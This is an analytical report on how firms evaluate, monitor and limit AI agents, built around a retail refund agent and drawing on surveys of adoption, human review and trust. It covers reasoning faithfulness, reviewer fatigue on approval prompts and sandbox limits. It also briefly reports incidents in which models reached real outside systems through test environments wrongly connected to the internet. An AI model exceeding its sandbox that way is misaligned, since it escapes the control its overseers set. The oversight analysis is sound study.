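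*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer, and warns that such reasoning is not always faithful. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the refund agent writes that the kettle arrived six days ago and is therefore within the 30-day limit, a developer could change "six" to "sixty" and let the model continue. If the model still pays the refund, the stated reason probably had little effect on the decision.

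If the agent now refuses, the delivery date evidently mattered. But the reasoning is still incomplete if it omits something else that mattered, such as the customer's angry tone. Reasoning can also be fully faithful and still wrong, for example if the agent relied on the delivery date but had misread it.

These tests need many reruns, so they suit a developer better than a clerk, who can only judge whether the agent's reasons sound right. How the reasons sound is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features that made people trust an explanation were not the same as those that predicted a correct answer. Where possible, a clerk should look at evidence the agent didn't write. For example, the response from the identity service is much better evidence than the agent's sentence "I have verified the customer".

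### Linking each claim to its source

The insurer's click-through summaries, which Yee and colleagues describe, put this idea into practice. Reviewers could compare each point with something the model had not written, which is an advantage over reading the model's reasons.

Besides the acceptance rate of nearly 95 percent, Yee and colleagues report that the links saved time and reduced second-guessing. They don't report how many summaries were correct, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that. Reviewers who accepted 95 of 100 summaries must have accepted at least 15 wrong ones if only 80 were correct, or rejected at least four good ones if 99 were. Reducing second-guessing is an improvement only if reviewers had been doubting correct summaries.

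Links are also limited because they lead only to what the summary includes. If a claims summary omits an exclusion on page 40, the reviewer may approve a claim the policy doesn't cover, even if every link works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a related problem with their own linked summaries, as some people accepted a wrong answer merely because it came with supporting evidence. One participant complained that citations lead readers along the agent's own path, so they never see other sources.

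The insurer could test whether its links improve reviewers' judgement by planting errors and omissions in a sample of summaries. The links would have helped if reviewers who had them caught more of these flaws than reviewers who didn't, without rejecting more of the good summaries.

### How people review agents at work

Participants in experiments know that their job is to check, whereas people at work also decide how much to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes as people gain experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for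 people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the trend may also exist because people who disliked the agent stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The study did not measure whether people interrupted the runs that were going wrong and left the good ones alone, so it can't show that experience made their trust better calibrated.

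Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence on approvals. It reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users judged them poorly. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

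Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own code. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as they review more requests. The refund clerk is in a similar position after approving 50 good refunds in a row.

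### When there is too much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

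| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved most of the extra work without it.

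The workload explains the pattern better than developers' growing trust in AI-written code. If trust were the main cause, reviewers should have given AI-written changes less attention than the rest. Instead, they were just as likely to review them and left about 9 percent more comments on them than on other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

Other evidence also suggests that people don't simply approve AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review,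 but the difference disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. A small number of prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

The thinner review at the software company did no visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people no longer looked for. The study gives the retailer reason to be cautious about counting approvals. If the number of refunds triples and the number of clerks doesn't, a clerk's approval will gradually become weaker evidence that a refund was checked carefully, even if the clerks' opinion of the agent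 never changes.

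## Does weak evaluation or poor visibility hold back adoption?

AI use can spread even as checking becomes less thorough, as it did at the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed. But companies that sell testing and monitoring tools usually say that firms want to use agents more and hold back because they can't test them or see what they do.

Many firms run agents without formal tests, so weak evaluation doesn't stop adoption altogether, but it may well limit how much important work firms give them. The available surveys can't show how large that effect is, because they measure it alongside worries about security, cost and unclear benefits, and because most come from vendors.

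### What firms name as barriers

Of the surveys, Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) most directly supports the claim that weak evaluation or poor visibility holds back adoption. Dynatrace, which sells observability software, commissioned a research firm to survey 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025. All were involved in agent projects at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Respondents could name several barriers to production. The most common were security, privacy or compliance (52 percent), "technical challenges in managing and monitoring agents at scale" (51 percent) and a shortage of skilled staff (44 percent).

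In Dynatrace's breakdown of the technical challenges, the most common was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent may act alone (45 percent), followed by limited visibility into how agents make or carry out decisions (41 percent). Dynatrace doesn't make clear whether everyone answered this question or only the 51 percent who had named technical challenges. If only the 51 percent did, about 21 percent of the whole sample cited limited visibility.

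The answers the survey offered matter more. All eight technical challenges concern controlling, monitoring or troubleshooting agents, or linking their work to business results. Neither list includes agents making too many mistakes or failing to connect to the company's systems. A respondent with either problem would have had to choose "other", which almost nobody did. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that monitoring agents is difficult, but it can't show that monitoring is a bigger obstacle than the problems it left out. These barriers also hadn't stopped everyone, since half of the respondents had agents in production for selected uses.

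In McKinsey's trust survey of about 500 organisations, nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. McKinsey infers that firms lack confidence in deploying agents safely more than they lack technical ability. That may be right, but many respondents were heads of risk, who would naturally name risks first. "Security and risk" also includes questions that testing can't settle. Testing can show whether a customer could trick a refund agent into revealing someone else's address, but not who would be liable.

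The Harvard Business Review survey, in which 6 percent of leaders fully trusted agents with core processes, also asked about obstacles. Kulp (2025) reports in *‘But is that real work?’* that 31 percent cited cybersecurity and privacy, 23 percent cited output quality, and 22 percent cited business processes that weren't ready for automation. Despite the low level of trust, 86 percent said their companies would invest more in agents over the next two years.

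### Do 5 percent of firms run agents, or 57 percent?

In March, Cisco (2026) announced security products intended to "remove a top barrier to agent adoption". It supported the launch with a survey of large customers, which found that 85 percent were experimenting with agents but only 5 percent had them in production. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco's warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that Cisco's Jeetu Patel attributes the gap to security.

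The two percentages don't show the cause, or even that the projects have stalled, because a firm that started a pilot in January and planned to launch in June would have counted as experimenting in March. It is also unclear what the 5 percent measures. Converge Digest's *Cisco Extends Zero Trust and AI Defense to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the share of organisations that had deployed agents "at scale", which is a much stricter test than having one in production.

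Other counts are far higher. Ellison's *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (2026) repeats Cisco's figures but also quotes 31 percent from S&P Global. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) quotes 19 percent. The highest figure comes from *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building, testing and observing agents.

| Figure from | Respondents | What counts | Share |
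|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Large customers | Agents in production, or "at scale" | 5% |
| Databricks, quoting another survey | Organisations | Agents deployed, mostly to a limited extent | 19% |
| S&P Global, quoted by Ellison | Organisations | At least one agent in production | 31% |
| Dynatrace | Leaders already involved in agent projects | Agents in production for selected uses | 50% |
| LangChain | People who answered a public survey, mostly in technology | Agents in production | 57% |

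The surveys took place within about a year of each other, so growth in agent use is unlikely to explain most of the spread in their figures. Surveys whose samples were closer to professional agent builders reported higher figures.

Adoption looks even worse when measured by pilots instead of firms. Ellison cites research by Anaconda and Forrester in which 88 percent of agent pilots never reached production. But if a firm runs ten pilots and each independently has a 12 percent chance of reaching production, the firm has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one agent into production. Most firms can therefore adopt agents even if most pilots fail, and it may be sensible for a firm to try ten cheap ideas to find one good one.

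### Databricks' sixfold difference

Firms' behaviour is better evidence of what holds them back than their own explanations. Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, examined usage records from more than 20,000 customers, mostly for the year to October 2025. Customers that used evaluation tools put nearly six times as many AI projects into production as those that didn't. Customers that used its governance tools put over 12 times as many into production as those that didn't. Databricks calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

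The projects include other kinds of AI as well as agents, and the report's description of its methods doesn't mention adjusting for customers' size or experience with AI. Size alone could produce a difference this large. Suppose 100 large firms each have 20 projects in production, 900 small firms each have two, and evaluation tools have no effect on these numbers. If 80 of the large firms and 36 of the small ones use the tools, the 116 users have 1,672 projects, or 14.4 each, and the 884 non-users have 2,128, or 2.4 each. Users then average about six times as many projects as non-users, although firms of the same size have the same number whether or not they use the tools.

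Cause and effect may also run the other way, with firms building first and buying the tools later. Wiley, a Databricks executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations start to worry about governance once they have "built enough that it starts to get nerve-wracking". This order seems especially likely for the governance product, which can, for example, limit how many requests an application may make. A retailer has little use for that until it has an application with real traffic.

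LangChain's survey allows a rough comparison of the same kind. Of its 1,340 respondents, 57.3 percent had agents in production and 29.5 percent did no evaluation. Among those with agents in production, 22.8 percent did none. If these figures describe the same people, Bayes' rule gives the share of non-evaluators who nevertheless had agents in production:

P(production | no evaluation) = 0.228 × 0.573 / 0.295 ≈ 44%.

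The share is 63 percent among respondents who did evaluate. The same calculation gives 66 percent for respondents with detailed tracing and 43 percent for those without it. Respondents who tested or traced their agents were therefore about one and a half times as likely to have one in production. This measure differs from Databricks' count of projects and has the same problems with size and direction. But it suggests that the sixfold figure is a poor guide to how much a firm would gain by buying an evaluation tool.

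### Agents in service without tests

The same 22.8 percent, about 175 people, worked at organisations that were running agents without formally evaluating them, which suggests that evaluation isn't a strict precondition for deployment. Some of these agents may be minor, since half of all respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain also didn't ask how well the agents worked.

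Visibility was much more common than evaluation in this group. Of the respondents, 89 percent had some form of observability, and 62 percent could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4 percent ran evaluations on test sets, and 37.3 percent evaluated live runs. Among those with agents in production, 94 percent had some observability and 71.5 percent had detailed tracing. A lack of visibility is probably not stalling many projects like the respondents'. When LangChain asked about the biggest barrier to production, the most common answer was the quality of the agent's work, which 32 percent named. Tests can help developers find and fix poor quality, but these respondents were describing a problem with the agent itself.

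Visibility looks much rarer outside specialist teams. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports a survey, run between October 2025 and January 2026, of more than 1,300 people who work with monitoring systems. Only 14 percent used observability for language-model applications in production, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The 14 percent is a share of all respondents, including those whose firms had no such applications to observe. Grafana, which sells monitoring software, says the figure is probably the survey's least reliable because the field was changing so fast.

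A more recent survey by Splunk, a monitoring vendor owned by Cisco, covered 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62 percent frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, while 56 percent cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 18 percent fall into both groups, and the true overlap is probably larger. 85 percent said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58 percent said they could reliably catch it.

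These engineers are not necessarily reckless. They find out fairly soon whether a diagnosis was right, because the repaired system either works or doesn't. They also choose tasks where a mistake is easy to undo, and about a quarter never let agents write new code. But because they lack measurements, they spend time double-checking the agent's reasoning before acting on it, which Pogorelec says has become known as the "verification tax", and 14 percent of respondents said recovery from outages had become slower since agents arrived. Weak evaluation may therefore reduce what a firm gains from an agent without stopping it from using one.

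### Developers used AI more while trusting it less

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI every year since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using AI tools at 44 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. In the site's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46 percent actively distrusted it.

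Google's DORA research programme, which studies software teams, also found high AI use alongside low trust. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 90 percent of nearly 5,000 technology professionals used AI in 2025, up 14 points in a year. Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report* contrasts this with a trust figure of 24 percent and uses the term "trust paradox".

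The paradox is smaller if people can use a tool without trusting it. A developer who expects errors can read and run the code and throw it away if it's wrong, so she risks little by asking for it. These figures are good evidence that individuals will take up AI tools before they trust them. They are weaker evidence that a retailer will do the same with a refund agent, because a customer who is mistakenly refunded $90 may not give it back. Stack Overflow's respondents also differ from year to year and, as Our World in Data points out, are not a random sample of developers, so the fall in trust doesn't prove that particular developers changed their minds.

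This year's results appear to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, reports that 87 percent have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the question changed. In 2025, developers rated how far they trusted the accuracy of the output, from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose among these statements:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
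|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow's total includes everyone except those who said they don't trust AI for most tasks and the 1 percent who were unsure or didn't use it. Someone who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could easily choose one of the included answers in 2026 without having changed her opinion, so these two surveys don't show whether trust rose or fell.

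Nearly half of developers said their trust depends on whether they can easily check the output. This supports the idea behind observability, though checking a piece of code is very different from reading an agent's trace. Only 7 percent would trust AI with important decisions, and usage is consistent with that. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66 percent of AI users use coding agents, but only 20 percent use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

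So trust may have little effect on whether people start using AI and a larger effect on what they let it do. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argues similarly in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that adoption has outpaced confidence and that the gap affects how quickly firms can scale AI. His company sells a product meant to give business AI more reliable knowledge, so he too has a reason to call trust the constraint. The same pattern could also appear without any difference in trust, because engineers have to answer for breaking a live system.

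### Other reasons why projects stall

A retailer might cancel even an accurate, thoroughly tested and fully traced refund agent because its order system is 25 years old or because clerks already handle refunds cheaply. When surveys list reasons like these, many respondents choose them.

McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization* draws on a survey of about 10,000 executives in mid-2025. Depending on the region, 39 to 40 percent cited organisational challenges such as change management and silos as a problem, 30 to 33 percent cited legacy systems and other inadequate technology, 28 to 32 percent cited a lack of clear strategy or leadership support, and 24 to 27 percent cited budgets. The table lists these answers alongside those from the other surveys.

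| Survey | Security or risk | Monitoring or quality | Integration, cost, benefit or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace | 52% | 51% managing and monitoring agents | 44% skills; 33% unclear business case; 32% budget or infrastructure; 31% resistance from staff or users |
| Harvard Business Review | 31% | 23% quality of output | 22% processes not ready |
| LangChain, biggest barrier only | 25% (firms with over 2,000 staff) | 32% quality of output | 20% slow responses |
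| McKinsey, 10,000 executives | – | – | 39–40% change management and silos; 30–33% legacy systems |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because some surveys let people choose several answers, while LangChain asked only for the biggest barrier. Within rows, security usually ranks at least as high as monitoring or quality, and practical obstacles rarely rank much lower. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of individual developers, 53 percent agreed that cost was a barrier to using agents and 46 percent that agents were difficult to integrate with their existing tools, though 87 percent were concerned about accuracy.

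Poor data probably matters more than these lists suggest, because none of these surveys reports it as a separate barrier. Half of Dynatrace's respondents validate agents' decisions by checking data quality, making it the most common method. In Grafana's survey, the most common reason for not using AI on critical tasks was having to supply too much context by hand (26 percent). Even careful monitoring won't stop a retailer's agent from getting refunds wrong if it doesn't know that the returns policy changed last week.

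Unclear benefits are harder to measure, but there are signs that early hopes were too high. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Eight in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said AI had made them more productive, but their companies' financial returns lag behind these personal gains.

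The research firm Gartner has forecast that firms will cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Ellison reports that the reasons are rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last is obviously connected with evaluation. The deadline is still a year away, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast was right. Sinch found that 74 percent of organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, but this doesn't confirm or refute the forecast, because a firm can withdraw one faulty agent and carry on with the project.

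Weak evaluation can also make an agent too expensive, because people have to spend more time checking its work. Suppose a retailer pays $2 for a clerk to handle a refund. An agent costs 50 cents a refund, but a clerk spends $1.60 worth of time checking each one, so the retailer loses 10 cents every time. If good test results let the clerk safely check only one refund in ten, the average cost of checking falls to 16 cents and the agent saves $1.34 a refund. A manager who cancels the project without those results will report a poor business case, so a survey that asks for the main barrier would not reveal that weak evaluation was the cause.

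Better evaluation can also reduce adoption by ending a project. If tests show that a retailer's agent mishandles one in six refunds, the retailer should probably keep it out of service.

### How a seller can shape the answer

Sellers' surveys tend to find the problems that their own products or services address. Dynatrace sells observability software and reports that monitoring is a leading barrier to adoption. Cisco sells security products and identifies security as a barrier. Workato, which co-sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey, sells software that connects business applications, and Kulp notes that it has an interest in presenting the coordination of agents as the solution. McKinsey advises on trust and organisational change, and one of its surveys found too little trust while another found too little organisational change.

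A seller can do all this without falsifying an answer, because it chooses whom to ask, what to ask, which answers to offer and which result to put in the headline. Dynatrace's own data show how much the wording can matter. When asked how their organisations validate agents' decisions, 27 percent of respondents said they recorded comprehensive logs and traces. When asked how they monitor agents, 52 percent said they used logging, metrics and traceability tools. A writer could quote the first figure to show that visibility is rare, or the second to show that it is common. The 25-point difference is much larger than Dynatrace's stated margin of error of 3.2 points, which covers only sampling error, and only if the sample is random.

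Readers can't correct for this by lowering every figure a seller publishes, because low figures can also serve the seller's interest. LangChain describes observability as "table stakes", meaning that everybody serious already has it. That claim is as good a reason to buy LangChain's product as a warning that hardly anybody has observability would be. Results inconvenient for the seller deserve more weight. Examples are Grafana's finding that only 15 percent of its respondents consider AI features an important reason to choose a monitoring tool, and LangChain's survey finding that many firms run agents without evaluating them.

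### A study that could show cause

Databricks already has records of when each customer first used an evaluation tool and when each project went into production. It could use them to compare customers that adopted the tools in, say, March with customers of the same size, industry and previous growth that hadn't yet done so. If the adopters' projects began to multiply in January, the firms probably bought the tools because they were already expanding. If the growth began only after March, the tools would look more like a cause, though something else might also have changed in March, such as the arrival of a new head of AI who favoured both testing and deployment.

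Random assignment would deal with that problem. Suppose 320 retailers are piloting the same supplier's refund agent. The supplier randomly gives 80 of them a test suite built from their own complaints, 80 a tool for inspecting traces, 80 both, and 80 only the usual support. After six months, it counts how many retailers in each group have put the agent into service. After a year, it measures the share of refunds the agent handles without approval, and independent reviewers check a sample for mistakes.

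The number of retailers matters because adoption is a yes-or-no result. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5 percent significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

If 30 percent of retailers would launch the agent without the test suite and having it raises this to 45 percent, *n* is about 160 per group. The design has enough retailers for this, because 160 get the test suite and 160 don't, and the tracing tool is split the same way. The design would miss most smaller effects.

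The supplier should leave the agent unchanged for the first six months, whatever faults the tests find, and only then start fixing them. Any difference in adoption before the fixes must come from what the retailers learned about the agent. If adoption rises only after the fixes, tests promote adoption mainly by leading to better agents, as Yee and colleagues describe. An earlier rise would mean that the information itself increases adoption.

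A supplier may be unable to control who uses which tools, since any retailer can buy its own. It could instead offer free help with testing to a random half and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose 42 percent of the first half and 36 percent of the second launch the agent, while 70 and 40 percent respectively test it properly. The estimated effect of testing is

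(42 − 36) / (70 − 40) = 0.2,

or 20 percentage points, among retailers that test only because of the offer. This works only if the offer affects launches through testing alone. If the visiting engineers also repair the connection to the payment service, the study will credit the tests with their work.

The same agent will do well at a retailer with tidy order records and badly at one without them. Good tests might persuade the first retailer to launch and the second to wait, so the most useful result could leave the overall adoption rate unchanged. To detect this, the supplier should have outside reviewers measure how well the agent performs at each retailer, keep those results from the retailers until the study ends, and then compare adoption separately for retailers where the agent did well and those where it did badly.

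## Can limits, human approval or outside assurance replace an organisation's own evaluation?

A retailer could do without a test suite if its refund agent only drafted refunds and a clerk paid or rejected each one. A bad draft would take up a minute of the clerk's time, and the agent could start work without anyone knowing its pass rate. Many firms run agents roughly this way, which is the best reason to doubt that formal evaluation is a precondition for using them.

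Limits like these reduce how much evaluation a firm needs, occasionally to almost none. They are a poor substitute for evaluation when the firm wants to know whether the agent is worth having, or wants to give it more freedom. Outside test results, certificates and reviews can help then, but only if somebody has tested the agent on work similar to the firm's own.

### Most of 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark

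Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or on trial. Every question was optional, so the percentages have different bases:

| Finding | Share | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
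| No benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| A workflow laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| LLM judges check the output | 52% | The same 31 respondents |
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |

The 74 percent represents about 23 people. Even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 57 to 86 percent. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the answers don't establish the claim in Pan and colleagues' abstract that agents "depend primarily on human evaluation".

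The 15 teams without a benchmark may still have evaluated their agents. Pan and colleagues define a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Teams without one gave different versions to different users and compared the results, collected feedback, or monitored the agent in service. Scoring real runs is also evaluation, even without a fixed set of tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that a firm can launch an agent without a benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it can launch one without measuring anything.

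Some teams had good reasons to avoid benchmarks. One builds voice agents for clients who each need their own tools and dialogue, so a shared set of tasks was impractical. Another uses an agent to prepare requests for insurers to approve patients' treatment. That team learns of a mistake only when a payment is lost or an approval is delayed, and building test data took months of expert work.

Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, mostly in the Americas, and advertised the survey largely through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Because they set out to study agents that had reached users, teams whose agents failed in development are missing, and the study can't show whether going without a benchmark makes failure more likely. The 2026 version of *Measuring Agents in Production*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives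 the same percentages, so its data are no newer.

### How limits take the place of tests

Reliability was the main concern of the people surveyed. When asked for their top priority in development, 38 percent chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. Pan and colleagues say that teams get agents into production despite this concern by restricting what the agents can do and where they can do it.

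One team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems but has read-only access. It writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to change. At another firm, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out. The worst either agent can do directly is waste an engineer's time or mislead her.

Only one of the 20 agents, which maintains computing infrastructure, was allowed to explore freely, and only in a *sandbox*, a closed copy of the working environment. Automated checks examined its changes before they could reach the live system. This works well for software because a program can run the code and check the result. A refund agent can practise issuing refunds in a sandbox, but no program can determine whether a real customer's kettle was cracked.

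*Narrow tools* restrict an agent even in the live system. Some teams hid production systems behind a simpler interface that offered only certain operations, or gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The retailer could go further and write its refund tool so that it pays each claim only once, and only if the identity service has confirmed a match. Then the agent could not pay a stranger even if it forgot the identity check. Here the limit does replace an evaluation of the agent, because the retailer has moved the rule from the model into ordinary code, which behaves the same way every time and is much easier to test.

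In a *fixed workflow*, people decide the order of the main tasks. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't skip one or add another.

A *limit on steps* brings in a person after the agent has taken a set number of steps alone. Nearly half of the agents in the survey took fewer than five steps before that happened. A limit guards against long runs, but a short run can do damage too. The kettle run with the possible double refund had five model calls and four tool calls, nine steps in all, so a ten-step limit would not have stopped it.

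Teams also *release internally first*, because employees can correct the agent's mistakes and the consequences are usually smaller. Employees made up 52 percent of the surveyed agents' users. Finally, a firm can make actions *reversible*. If the retailer waits a day before paying each refund, it can cancel any mistaken one that somebody notices in that time.

These limits protect against different things. Applied to three of the refund agent's possible mistakes, they would have the following effects:

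| Limit | Second refund for the same kettle | Refund without an identity check | Honest customer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, clerk pays | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk, if refusals also need approval |
| Refund tool pays once per claim, after an identity match | Prevented | Prevented | No effect |
| $100 cap on each refund | No effect on a $45 refund | Loss of at most $100 | No effect |
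| One-day hold on payments | Prevented if someone spots it in time | Prevented if someone spots it in time | No effect |

Limits can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems because test environments that were supposed to be offline were connected to the internet. The retailer should therefore test its refund cap by attempting a $101 refund before relying on it.

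### A harmless agent may still be useless

Most limits restrain what an agent does, so they offer little protection against an agent that does too little. A refund agent that rejected every claim would never exceed its cap, and three of the four limits in the table would not help an honest customer whom it wrongly refused.

A harmless agent can also be a bad investment. If half of a read-only agent's bug reports are wrong, engineers may spend more time reading them than the agent saves. To find out, their employer has to count the correct reports and compare the result with how the engineers managed before. Only 39 percent of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26 percent said they had no meaningful baseline. Of those who had evaluated alternatives, 83 percent preferred the agent, which is encouraging, but they had already chosen to deploy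 one.

Another weakness of approval is that it depends on the reviewers' judgement, and people often accept plausible mistakes. Pan and colleagues suggest that firms may deliberately keep human checking in their agent designs even as the technology improves. That may be true, particularly where an expert has to sign the result anyway, as with a medical document. But once there are too many refunds to check them all, the retailer needs to know where the agent goes wrong to choose sensibly which ones its clerks should see.

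Two of the interviewed teams had found a way round this. An LLM judge gives each of the agent's responses a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Requiring approval for the low-scoring responses is a safeguard. Reviewing the random sample is a form of evaluation, because the team can use it to estimate how often the agent's high-scoring responses are wrong.

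### Have firms loosened the limits since 2025?

When Pan and colleagues did their interviews, the leading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents now take on much longer jobs, which makes step limits awkward. Under a ten-step limit, an agent that needs 200 steps would have to pause for a person 20 times. Most people would soon stop checking its work carefully, or raise the limit.

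By the end of 2025, some products already let agents work without stopping for human approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available by 31 December. Six of the 13 business platforms let a deployed agent start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish without any human involvement. HubSpot's agents asked for approval by default but could run without it when a background event triggered them. Other suppliers required approval only for particular actions. Four agents, for example, paused before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

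These describe what the products permit, whereas Pan and colleagues asked what teams do, so the two studies can't establish a trend. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic has replaced most manual approvals in Claude Code with an automated check by default, and the refund agents that Amazon Web Services launched this month can pay customers. But the share of firms in VentureBeat's surveys that expected to keep human approval for software changes doubled between July and August. Firms are probably moving from approving every few steps to approving only consequential actions, at least for coding. Only a repeat of the 2025 survey would show how far this has gone with agents that deal with customers.

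### How much evidence does a wider limit need?

Suppose the retailer's clerks approve every refund, and a manager wants to let the agent pay small ones alone. Let *c* be the cost of a clerk's check, *s* the share of wrong refunds that a clerk would catch, and *L* the average loss on a wrong refund. If the agent gets a share *f* of refunds wrong, checking one refund saves *fsL* on average. The check is worth its cost only if

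f > c / (sL).

The table below uses the $1.60 cost per check from the earlier example and assumes that clerks catch 80 percent of wrong refunds. The last column shows how many refunds in a row the agent would have to get right before the manager could be 95 percent confident that the agent's failure rate is under the threshold.

| Agent may pay alone up to | Average loss on a wrong refund | Failure rate below which checks cost more than they save | Faultless refunds needed |
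|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12 | 16.7% | 17 |
| $100 | $60 | 3.3% | 89 |
| $500 | $300 | 0.7% | 448 |

With a $20 limit, the retailer needs only 17 good refunds, which its clerks might see in a morning. If mistakes are cheap enough, almost any evidence of competence will do, so a team that starts with a tight limit and no test suite may be acting rationally.

By the same arithmetic, the retailer has to know more about the agent as it raises the limit. At $500 it needs about 26 times as much evidence. That evidence also has to come from refunds of about that size, because expensive orders attract more fraud and a good record on kettle refunds is weak evidence about laptop refunds. The formula leaves out angry customers and legal trouble, which would raise the standard further.

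Approvals can supply the evidence if the retailer keeps the agent's proposal, the clerk's decision and the reason for any difference. The clerk should sometimes decide before seeing the proposal, because otherwise she may just agree with it. Once the agent has a good enough record with refunds of up to $100, the manager can let it pay those without approval, still require approval for larger refunds, and have clerks check a random sample of the refunds it pays without approval.

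That record covers only one version of the agent. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep running old models beside new ones because switching to a newer model broke the agent's workflow. A retailer that changes its model should therefore return to a lower limit until the new version's record justifies the higher one. A test suite helps here, even if the firm began without one, because it can produce hundreds of results overnight, while live refunds might take weeks to produce as many.

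### What suppliers disclose

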